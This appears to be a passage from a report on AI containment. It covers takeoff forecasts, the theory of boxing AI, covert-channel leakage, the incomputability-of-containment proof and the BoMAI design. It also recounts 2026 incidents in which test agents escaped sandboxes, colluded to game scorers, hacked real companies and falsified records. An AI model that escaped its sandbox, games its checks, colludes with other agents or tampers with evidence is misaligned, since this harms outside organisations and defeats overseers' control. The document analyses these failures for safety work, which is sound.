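A doubled pace does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun. Anthropic's computing power is still growing, and acceleration that depends on ever more hardware or staff would stall if those inputs stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore looks for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up progress even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. A software-driven explosion needs such acceleration, as Chan and colleagues note, but the explosion could also begin and then die out.

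The paper's basic condition adds the strength of two feedback loops:

(effect of existing algorithms on new improvements) + (effect of AI capability on new improvements) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The first term has historically been below 1 because ideas become harder to find, so AI has to make up the difference through the second loop. If the first term were 0.6, the second loop would need a strength above 0.4.

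Cunningham and his co-authors tested whether current systems meet the condition, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. They calculated that each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times at 15%. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, though they saw evidence that it was getting stronger.

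This is some evidence that an explosion had not begun by mid-2026, but the figures are rough. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The 9% figure depends on reported productivity, a kind of evidence METR distrusts. The figure also predates METR's work inside Anthropic, and nobody has published a new calculation using those results.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. The acceleration at Anthropic makes an early explosion more plausible but doesn't show how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

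### What the forecasts date

People disagree about when an intelligence explosion might start partly because they define recursive self-improvement differently. According to METR's note, some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. Recursive self-improvement has already started in the first sense, but no company claims to have AI that improves itself without people.

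The earliest prominent date comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) placed the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027. Such a system could write any program its developers wanted but might still need people to decide which experiments were worth running. The date is part of one detailed scenario, so it should not be read as a median forecast. The group also forecasts the arrival of a similar milestone, an automated coder that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company.

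OpenAI's target for March 2028 is more demanding, because it calls for an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment. The date is a goal, and the company has strong reasons to set an ambitious one.

Chan and colleagues estimate that AI will automate months-long AI research projects in mid-2028. They extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that AI can complete in about half of its attempts. The horizon at first doubled roughly every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months.

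The timeline depends heavily on which trend is used. Going from an eight-hour task to one of about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, requires six doublings, which take a year and a half at the recent rate and three and a half years at the older one. Expectations have already moved since August 2025, when METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* said only that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held.

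Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions for two kinds of general AI. In late July 2026 the community forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker standard requires one system to pass a form of the Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and a mathematics exam, and explore an old video game. The stronger standard includes a harder Turing test and a robotic task, assembling a complicated model car. Neither standard includes AI research, so a system could meet the weaker one without being much use as a researcher, or transform research without being able to build the car.

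The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave the latest date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a median of 2050, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, was 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

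Both medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. Someone who held both views would reach even odds of AGI only after 2050, once 62.5% of the conditional probability had accumulated (62.5% of 80% is 50%).

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI can do all of a leading company's programming | March 2027, in a scenario |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a target |
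| Chan and colleagues | AI can complete months-long research projects | Mid-2028, if the recent trend continues |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system", including a robotic test | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |

The first three rows are the most relevant to when an intelligence explosion might start. Programming has abundant data and quick, automatic tests, so AI could master it long before it outperformed the best teachers or lawyers. Someone could therefore expect an automated coder in 2028 and the institute's version of AGI much later without contradicting themselves.

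But differing definitions cannot explain the whole gap. If automated research set off an explosion in 2028, the resulting systems would probably master the other occupations within a few years, so the institute's version of AGI would arrive well before 2050. Anyone who accepts both dates must therefore expect the explosion to be delayed, run slowly or fizzle out. The experts answered in April and May 2026, before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Those findings are a reason to give the earlier dates more weight, though they concern only one company.

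### How long takeoff would last

Few forecasters give a separate figure for the length of takeoff. *AI 2027* puts it at under a year, with superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating METR's findings also leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the current speed-up is several months ahead of the AI Futures scenario.

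These estimates are much shorter than the usual range of expert forecasts suggests, but they assume that each gain will bring the next one sooner. Research on bottlenecks and generation times has not settled whether that is true, so the estimates are not independent evidence of a fast takeoff. One doubling of the pace over a year is not enough to tell whether a second would take six months or three years.

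### Forecasting a solution to the control problem

Metaculus has also carried a question on whether the control problem will be solved before general AI arrives. Bostrom's control problem includes both capability control and motivation selection, so we could not tell from a forecast that it will be solved whether to expect a secure box or an aligned AI.

The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a solution. A forecasting question can specify which exams general AI must pass, but a control method has to work on systems that do not yet exist. If the question resolved when most experts agreed that the problem was solved, forecasters would be predicting expert opinion. A mathematical proof would be more objective but would cover only the systems and assumptions in the proof. The most direct test would be to observe whether a superintelligence behaves safely, but the result would come too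 late to help anyone decide whether to build one.

In October 2026, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI held a workshop where Conitzer's group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. One person withdrew because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others proposed conditions ranging from fewer cybersecurity weaknesses to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI. Conitzer thought the proposals differed so widely because the participants were imagining different outcomes.

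Forecasters who answer a question about "solving" control may likewise have different problems in mind, and averaging their probabilities doesn't remove the ambiguity. They also have little incentive to forecast the worst outcomes accurately, since nobody would collect points for correctly predicting a failure that ended civilization. A community forecast could still show whether its users are hopeful or worried, but it would be very poor evidence that a particular containment method will be ready in time.

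## How containment works and what has been proved about it

Forecasters have no agreed test for a solution to the control problem, but computer scientists have had a fairly exact definition of containment for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how people could run a program they did not trust without letting it pass their data to anyone else. For example, a borrowed program that calculates a customer's taxes might secretly send the figures to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this confinement, and he sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

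- Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can write something that another program later reads.
- Legitimate channels carry output that the program is supposed to produce. A bill for its services, for example, could encode the customer's income in the last few digits.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. If two programs share a computer, one can signal to the other by working harder or less hard and so changing the computer's speed.

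The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. If it needs another program, that one must be trustworthy or also confined. Lampson added a rule he called masking to deal with covert channels. The customer decides in advance what outsiders will be able to observe, for instance that every run takes exactly one hour, and the operating system enforces that choice.

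Lampson's untrusted program contained only the tricks its author put there. A contained AI might find new ones by itself, and people would read its output.

### The parts of a box

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, set out what a container for AGI would have to guarantee. They see containment mainly as a way to test a system before anyone understands its abilities or goals. Their example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. Such an AI has no reason to distinguish the game's intended rules from its bugs, since both are part of its world. If a bug raises its score, it will look for more, perhaps in the software that runs the game and then on the server underneath. It could escape the container this way without any hostility towards people. Testing is the main way to find out whether an AI would do this, but the tests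 themselves may be unsafe.

A developer would probably begin with physical isolation, running the AI on hardware with no connection to any network. The aim is to leave the AI only the intended input and output channels, but disconnection alone doesn't achieve this. Babcock and colleagues warn that staff may create their own connections to get around technical problems. An isolated AI might also falsify test results or alter its hardware. The researchers therefore require a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after each test so that the AI cannot leave anything behind.

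Some channels have to stay open for the AI to be useful. Communication restrictions limit who may exchange messages with it, how often and in what form. The form matters because a rich output, such as an image, can carry a hidden message. Developers also have to separate experiments that share hardware, or two contained AIs could exchange information that neither is allowed to send outside.

Limiting computing resources, a form of Bostrom's stunting, restricts how many artificial researchers can run at once. But better software gets more work out of the same hardware. By the end of the 17-month worked example, it gets about 500 times as much. A developer relying on this limit would have to prevent the AI from improving its own software, or keep removing hardware as the software improved. For this reason, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy,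 2017) considers self-modification particularly important to monitor.

Tests inside the box are worth running only if developers can trust the results. The logs must accurately record what the AI did, and the AI must be unable to edit them. Developers must also be able to repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result, so that they can examine suspicious behaviour more closely. Tripwires must shut the system down if it explores parts of its surroundings that it was designed to leave alone, and the AI should be unable to remove the tripwires or study them in detail. An AI that knows about a test will probably want to pass it, even if it lacks the property being tested.

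The last part of the box is the gatekeeper. In role-playing experiments, people acting as the AI have talked gatekeepers into releasing them. Babcock and his co-authors conclude that an untrusted AI beyond some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations. At a still higher level, even its log files would need to be handled with great care, because a person has to read them. The 2017 guidelines add that an alarm may have to hide the details of what set it off, so a gatekeeper might have to shut down a system without knowing exactly what it had done.

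No single mechanism provides all of this. For the guidelines, Babcock and colleagues checked major products for isolating programs against a public database of software flaws, and every one had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They recommend several dissimilar layers, so that the AI has to break one before it can attack the next, with detectors that alert the developers to the first breach. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of breaking each of three layers, it would break all three once in a thousand attempts. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, because an AI able to find a flaw in one layer is more likely to find one in the next. The detectors may therefore be more valuable than the extra layers, since they give people a chance to act while other layers are still intact.

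### Safety against usefulness

Each of these protections makes the AI harder to work with. Babcock and colleagues classify containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment, such as an accessible off switch, takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or its development. Heavy containment, such as restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers, severely reduces its usefulness.

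In 2016, some researchers thought light containment was enough for the research of the time, but unlikely to be enough for an AGI that had shown it could improve itself. Heavy containment is easier to defend with theoretical arguments, though only against particular kinds of leak. But if it prevents researchers from using their normal tools, someone may disable a vital protection to get a job done. A strict design could then be less safe in practice than a moderate one that people are willing to use.

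How much inconvenience is worth accepting depends on what the box is for. Like Bostrom, Babcock and colleagues see containment as a stopgap that protects people while developers test systems with more robust safety properties, such as an AI that learns what people value or one that doesn't resist correction. A box for that purpose can be slow and awkward, because developers mainly use it to learn about the AI. A box around an AI that is supposed to do most of a company's research has to let far more information through.

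### How much a box lets out

Chalmers considers the extreme case of trading usefulness for safety, a "leakproof" singularity in which the AI is confined to a simulated world and no information passes between that world and ours. He concludes that such a system is impossible, or at least pointless, because the AI must affect us in some way to be of any use or interest, and even watching it lets information out.

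A channel that can carry N distinguishable messages lets out at most log₂ N bits of information. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most one bit, and twenty answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, messages.

A 500-word page of free text has about 3,000 characters, including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, each character could carry up to log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Ordinary English carries much less, because most letters are predictable from the ones before. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that it carries about one bit per letter.

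Covert channels can let out much more information than a design's narrow official output. Suppose the AI has no output, but its keepers can see to the nearest second when a run of up to a day stops. The run can stop at any of 86,400 moments, so its stopping time can carry up to 16.4 bits. If the AI instead gives yes-or-no answers, and each can arrive at any second within a minute, an answer has 120 possible forms instead of two and can carry up to 6.9 bits instead of one.

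| Design | What the keepers see | Most that it lets out |
|---|---|---|
| No output | Nothing | 0 bits |
| No output | When a run of up to a day stops | 16.4 bits |
| Yes-or-no answers | 20 answers, released on a fixed schedule | 20 bits |
| Yes-or-no answers | 20 answers, each at any second within a minute | 138 bits |
| Free text | A page of ordinary English | About 3,000 bits |
| Free text | A page of any letters and spaces | About 14,300 bits |

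Chalmers is right about the first row. A box that lets out nothing gives its keepers no reason to run the AI, and every useful design leaks. But sorting designs into leakproof and leaky ignores most of what a designer can control. A page of English lets out about 150 times as much information as twenty scheduled answers. An AI limited to those answers could not present an argument, tell a story or hand over a working program. Masking also works as Lampson intended, since releasing the answers on a schedule reduces the information released from 138 bits to 20.

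The number of bits an AI can send is a better guide to the risk of persuasion than to the risk of harm. Twenty yes-or-no answers can steer the operators to any one of a million candidate designs, and a single false "yes" could convince them that a dangerous design is safe. The 2017 guidelines are therefore too optimistic when they say that earlier proposals for narrow channels make it impossible for even a superintelligence to trick an operator into doing something dangerous. That would be true only if the operators could check each answer themselves or never did anything risky because of one. Babcock and his co-authors left the question of how much an AI can safely communicate to future work.

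### The proof that containment is incomputable

People might inspect each of an AI's actions and allow only the harmless ones, instead of restricting everything it does. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can do this correctly in every case. It adapts Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can decide whether a computer program will eventually stop.

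Turing's result, known as the undecidability of the halting problem, has a short proof. Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a program will halt or run forever. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and acts on the world according to its result, R(D). Two definitions matter most:

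- Harm(R, D) is a procedure that always finishes and correctly answers whether running R on D will harm humans. The proof does not need a detailed account of harm. It assumes only that at least one explicit operation, HarmHumans(), harms people and takes a finite time.
- To contain the machine is to prevent it from acting whenever R(D) would harm humans and to let it act in all other cases. A control procedure that also blocks harmless actions does not count as containment.

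The argument then takes four steps.

1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so running it cannot harm anyone.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then carries out HarmHumans(). It reaches the second instruction only if T halts, so it harms people if T halts and harms nobody if T runs forever.
3. Suppose that Harm works for every program. Applied to HaltHarm, it would reveal whether T halts. Since T and I could be anything, it would solve the halting problem.
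4. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

Suppose T checks the even numbers greater than 2 in order and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, says that no such number exists. To decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous, the inspector would have to settle the conjecture. The programs can be made as hard to analyse as one likes, and Turing's proof guarantees that any given inspector will fail on some of them.

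To extend its argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, R, the paper assumes that R can simulate any program on any input. Containing R would then require a correct answer for every program it might run. The paper concludes that the containment problem is incomputable, which means that no single algorithm solves every instance.

### What the theorem leaves open

Press coverage made the result sound much broader. The Max Planck Society titled its press statement *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which allows no exceptions. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, answered this reading. The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide correctly for every program, but developers need to know only about the particular program they intend to run.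 Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

CSER also rejects the assumption that connects the theorem to superintelligence, namely that a superintelligent AI would run arbitrary programs. An AI may be able to run any program in principle, as a person with pencil and paper can, but engineers could design it not to run arbitrary ones. Solving the problems people care about does not require running arbitrary programs.

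An example used by Alfonseca and colleagues shows that a problem can be undecidable in general but solvable in a particular case. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before halting, for a given number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had not settled the case of five states, where about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed the proof by studying the machines that remained.

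The theorem also does not rule out ordinary isolation. A sealed box blocks harmless and harmful actions alike, without predicting what the AI will do. The proof itself relies on isolation in its first step to ensure that T cannot hurt anyone. "Contained" in the paper's title therefore means stopping every harmful action without ever stopping a harmless one, which is more demanding than boxing.

Dropping the second half of that demand changes the result. A computer can easily apply a rule that blocks everything, and that rule never permits harm. A less drastic rule would allow an action only if a checker proved within an hour that the action was harmless. It would block many safe actions, including some versions of HaltHarm whose first part never finishes. But if the proofs were sound and described the world accurately, it would never approve a harmful action. The theorem makes some errors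 unavoidable, but the designer can make them all on the cautious side, which trades usefulness for safety.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that can be made very small but never zero. They doubt that existing methods of proof would help much, because these work only for restricted kinds of program, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as input. This practical objection is stronger than the theorem, because a proof of harmlessness needs a mathematical description of harm and of how people will react to what the AI does, and nobody has one. CSER agrees that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to foresee.

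In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that even small error rates are unacceptable when the survival of humanity is at stake. He grants that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, but he is concerned with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. If an inspector makes one error per thousand decisions on average, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is 63%. If the rate is one per billion, the chance is about one in a million. Both figures assume that errors occur at random, but a hostile AI would look for the cases that its inspector gets wrong. Yampolskiy's argument shows a practical difficulty that is a good reason not to rely on an inspector alone, but it doesn't prove that control is mathematically impossible.

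Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that we may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, a generalization of the halting result under which no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox (2024) disagrees in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He develops a separate mathematical treatment of traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether they are decidable. This doesn't provide a working test for any of them. Fox calls certainty about an AI's behaviour a tremendously high bar, but thinks developers may be able to reach it for certain systems and properties, such as whether people can switch the system off.

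### A boxed agent with nothing to gain outside

An inspector would have less to catch if the AI had no reason to influence the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) and proves that, under certain assumptions, it eventually has no such motive.

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, meaning it chooses actions to get as much numerical reward as possible. Developers normally intend the reward to measure how well the agent does its task, but a very capable agent might get more reward by taking control of the reward's source and preventing people from interfering. Almost any power over the world would help with that, so the agent would have an incentive to escape.

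Cohen and colleagues remove this motive by combining a box with a short horizon. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step BoMAI displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. A fixed number of steps, m, makes up an episode, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize only the expected total for the current episode:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m

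If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens and all remaining rewards are zero. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each worth up to one point, and at step 40 BoMAI could persuade the operator to go out and do something for it. Doing so would lose it up to 60 points. Even an all-knowing BoMAI could not make up for that loss through anything that happened outside, because this episode's rewards would already be fixed and BoMAI does not count rewards from later episodes.

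However, BoMAI has to learn all this from experience, and it might learn the wrong thing. Its reward could be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. As long as the two have always matched, BoMAI's observations fit both hypotheses equally well. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI might gain reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number.

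Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is ½, a hypothesis that needs ten more units than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Simulating the room should take less memory than simulating the room and the outside world together. Since nothing gets in or out while the door is shut, an accurate hypothesis can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it between episodes, when using memory is not penalised.

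As β approaches zero, the penalty becomes more severe. The main theorem is that the probability then approaches 1 that BoMAI will, from some episode onwards, use only hypotheses in which its actions cannot change its rewards through the outside world. An extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), also counts a hypothesis's internal computing states as memory, so information stored there no longer avoids the penalty.

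BoMAI would also be useful, since it answers in free text. In some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions, mostly when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from this. The authors prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and relies on the mentor less and less. They expect it to do far better than any human, but this is speculation.

The proof depends on several assumptions that current AI systems do not meet or that nobody has established:

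| Assumption | Real systems |
|---|---|
| No information leaves the room during an episode. | Companies run their models in networked data centres, and many of the models use the internet. |
| The agent pursues the current episode's reward and nothing else. | Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward, which does not guarantee that the finished model has this goal or so short a horizon. |
| The true description of the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. | BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world many times over, which no real computer can do. |
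| Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that gives BoMAI a reason to act outside needs more memory than the true one. | Nobody has proved this, and current models do not choose among hypotheses by such a rule. |
| Nobody has tampered with the computer. | This depends on the same security that the box is supposed to provide. |

The fourth assumption has some empirical support. Cohen and colleagues found that, among above-median entries on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, agents used more memory in larger environments. This fits the assumption in general, but it is weak evidence about the case that matters, in which a mistaken hypothesis might need very little extra memory.

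The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and the theorem doesn't show when BoMAI becomes safe. Its designers argue that it would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible but isn't part of the proof. In an intelligence explosion, developers would have to establish the guarantee again for every successor with a different design.

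An AI with no motive to influence the world does not necessarily want to protect it. BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people could discover the mistakes and try again, for example by asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its proposal. This works as long as no single piece of bad advice does irreversible damage. They worry more that BoMAI might threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. But BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

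BoMAI's designers hope that developers can use parts of the design in practical systems, even though BoMAI itself could never run. Short episodes, with all rewards fixed before any output leaves the box, seem the easiest part to copy. But they are a poor match for the long research projects that AI companies want their systems to carry out, in which an agent may work for days and its success depends on what it changes along the way.

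## What the containment failures of 2026 show

The proof about BoMAI assumes a room that no information leaves. In 2026, AI companies relied on sandboxes, which are much less strict. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that runs an AI agent's commands and is meant to contain their effects. During the spring and summer, agents from several developers reached the internet from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of real organizations.

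The best-documented cases come from tests of hacking ability. To measure the most a model can do, testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking and ask it to break into a practice target. This leaves the sandbox as the main protection. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in their sandbox, while Anthropic and Meta relied on barriers that people had set up wrongly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately allowed internet access.

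### A flaw that the agents found

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation whose 898 tasks require a model to exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work offline, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes depended on, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity.

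METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, recorded more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster.

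Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing its credentials. OpenAI withdrew and encrypted the research model, reported the flaws in the sandbox service to its vendor, and paused some training.

The agents were trying to get a better test result. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents joined the attack to look for solutions, but METR and Redwood found that the most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating but thought the scorer might reject it. OpenAI says its scorer did not make the check they were guarding against, so the attack gained them nothing. Babcock and colleagues illustrated much the same danger with their Super Mario player.

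Better engineering would have helped, but it probably wouldn't have been enough, because repairs fix only the flaws people know about and the agents keep searching for others. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. It also had a chance to repair the sandbox when heavy use by the agents crashed the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI finished rebuilding the service on 8 July, and agents were back on the internet the same day.

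The 1,200 sandboxes also offered much less protection than their number suggests, because they all depended on the same service and agents could pass a discovery made in one sandbox to the rest. A design without that shared service would have contained the damage better, but it would still have had to withstand agents willing to put enormous effort into finding a way through.

### Barriers set up wrongly

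OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. Four of those runs affected the same organization, so Anthropic counts three incidents. The earliest dated from April.

The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs some of Anthropic's evaluations. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. The models used only basic methods and did not have to bypass any barrier.

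In the most serious incident, Claude took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organization's live data. In another, 15 outside systems ran harmful code that Claude had published, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's network. The third incident affected one company's application. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified Irregular and the three organizations on 27 July. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

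Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another organization during a test. In a letter questioning Meta's safeguards, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also traces the internet access to a configuration error by Irregular. A Meta spokesperson blamed the same error in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, by Mann, reports that the model changed the other company's internal systems. It is unclear from Meta's public statements how long the break-in went undetected.

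Ordinary care could have prevented these failures. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem. Such checks are much easier than finding unknown flaws, but they have to work every time and in every environment, including those that contractors run, since one contractor's mistakes exposed the models of two leading developers.

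The wrong setup also weakened the models' restraint. Because the instructions ruled out internet access, Claude at first treated real companies as part of the exercise. The three models responded differently as evidence built up that the companies were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this progression somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

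Testers do not always agree on whether a barrier was flawed or misconfigured. On 7 August the security firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped from a free sandboxing tool published by AISI. The model did not then attack anyone. AISI replied that the tool had worked as designed and that Frontier Security had misconfigured it, according to Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet*. If a security firm can misconfigure a good tool, the tool's designers still need to improve it, because its safety depends on how people set it up.

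### Internet access allowed on purpose

AISI had its own incident that summer, while comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and in 10 runs agents used that access to act against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent.

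Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Out-of-bounds actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff received an alert on 28 July and within an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind.

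No agent escaped from the sandbox or attacked AISI's other systems. The sandbox worked as designed, so a stronger one of the same kind would have made no difference. AISI's mistake was in what it chose to let through. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time and is building controls that allow only particular connections.

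Some test instructions also led agents to conclude, mistakenly, that they could not solve the task within its limits. That probably encouraged them to look outside those limits, but it does not fully explain their behavior, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with adequate instructions.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

| Case | Activity began | Testers uncovered it | Delay |
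|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest incident | April | 24 July | At least 12 weeks |
| OpenAI agents' first unauthorized internet access | 26 May | 19 July | 54 days |
| OpenAI agents' main attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| AISI's agents | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs. One internal team had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was.

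These delays had more to do with where people were looking than with how well the agents hid. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos, quoted in the Hindustan Times, calls AI a "very noisy" adversary. METR and Redwood found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but the agents did try to tamper with the evidence. According to Greenblatt, more than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications were easy to spot, and the investigators did not see any agent succeed in changing the original records. A more capable system with a reason to hide could be much harder to detect.

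OpenAI already had monitors that scan the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitors will work in future, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. They may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before.

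### An illustration of scale

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that ran 30,000 similar tests a day would have an incident about every day and a half. If each of the two million artificial researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate completed one run a day, there would be about 43 incidents a day.

These figures illustrate scale and do not predict the results of ordinary use. Anthropic's runs were cyber evaluations, in which the model's task is to break into systems, and the usual safeguards were off. Ordinary research runs would probably go wrong less often, though they may last longer and have access to more valuable systems.

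The rate is uncertain even in the setting where it was measured. If the incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval for three events would run from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The true range is wider because the incidents shared a cause. Counting the six affected runs instead of the three incidents doubles the rate. The count also leaves out a fourth hacking incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, according to Reuters.

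AISI's rate of ten affected runs in 122, or about one in 12, is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's six in 141,006. Open internet access, the choice of models and the difficulty of the task could all have contributed to this difference. A failure rate for a model or a sandbox means little without a description of the conditions.

### Talking the gatekeeper round

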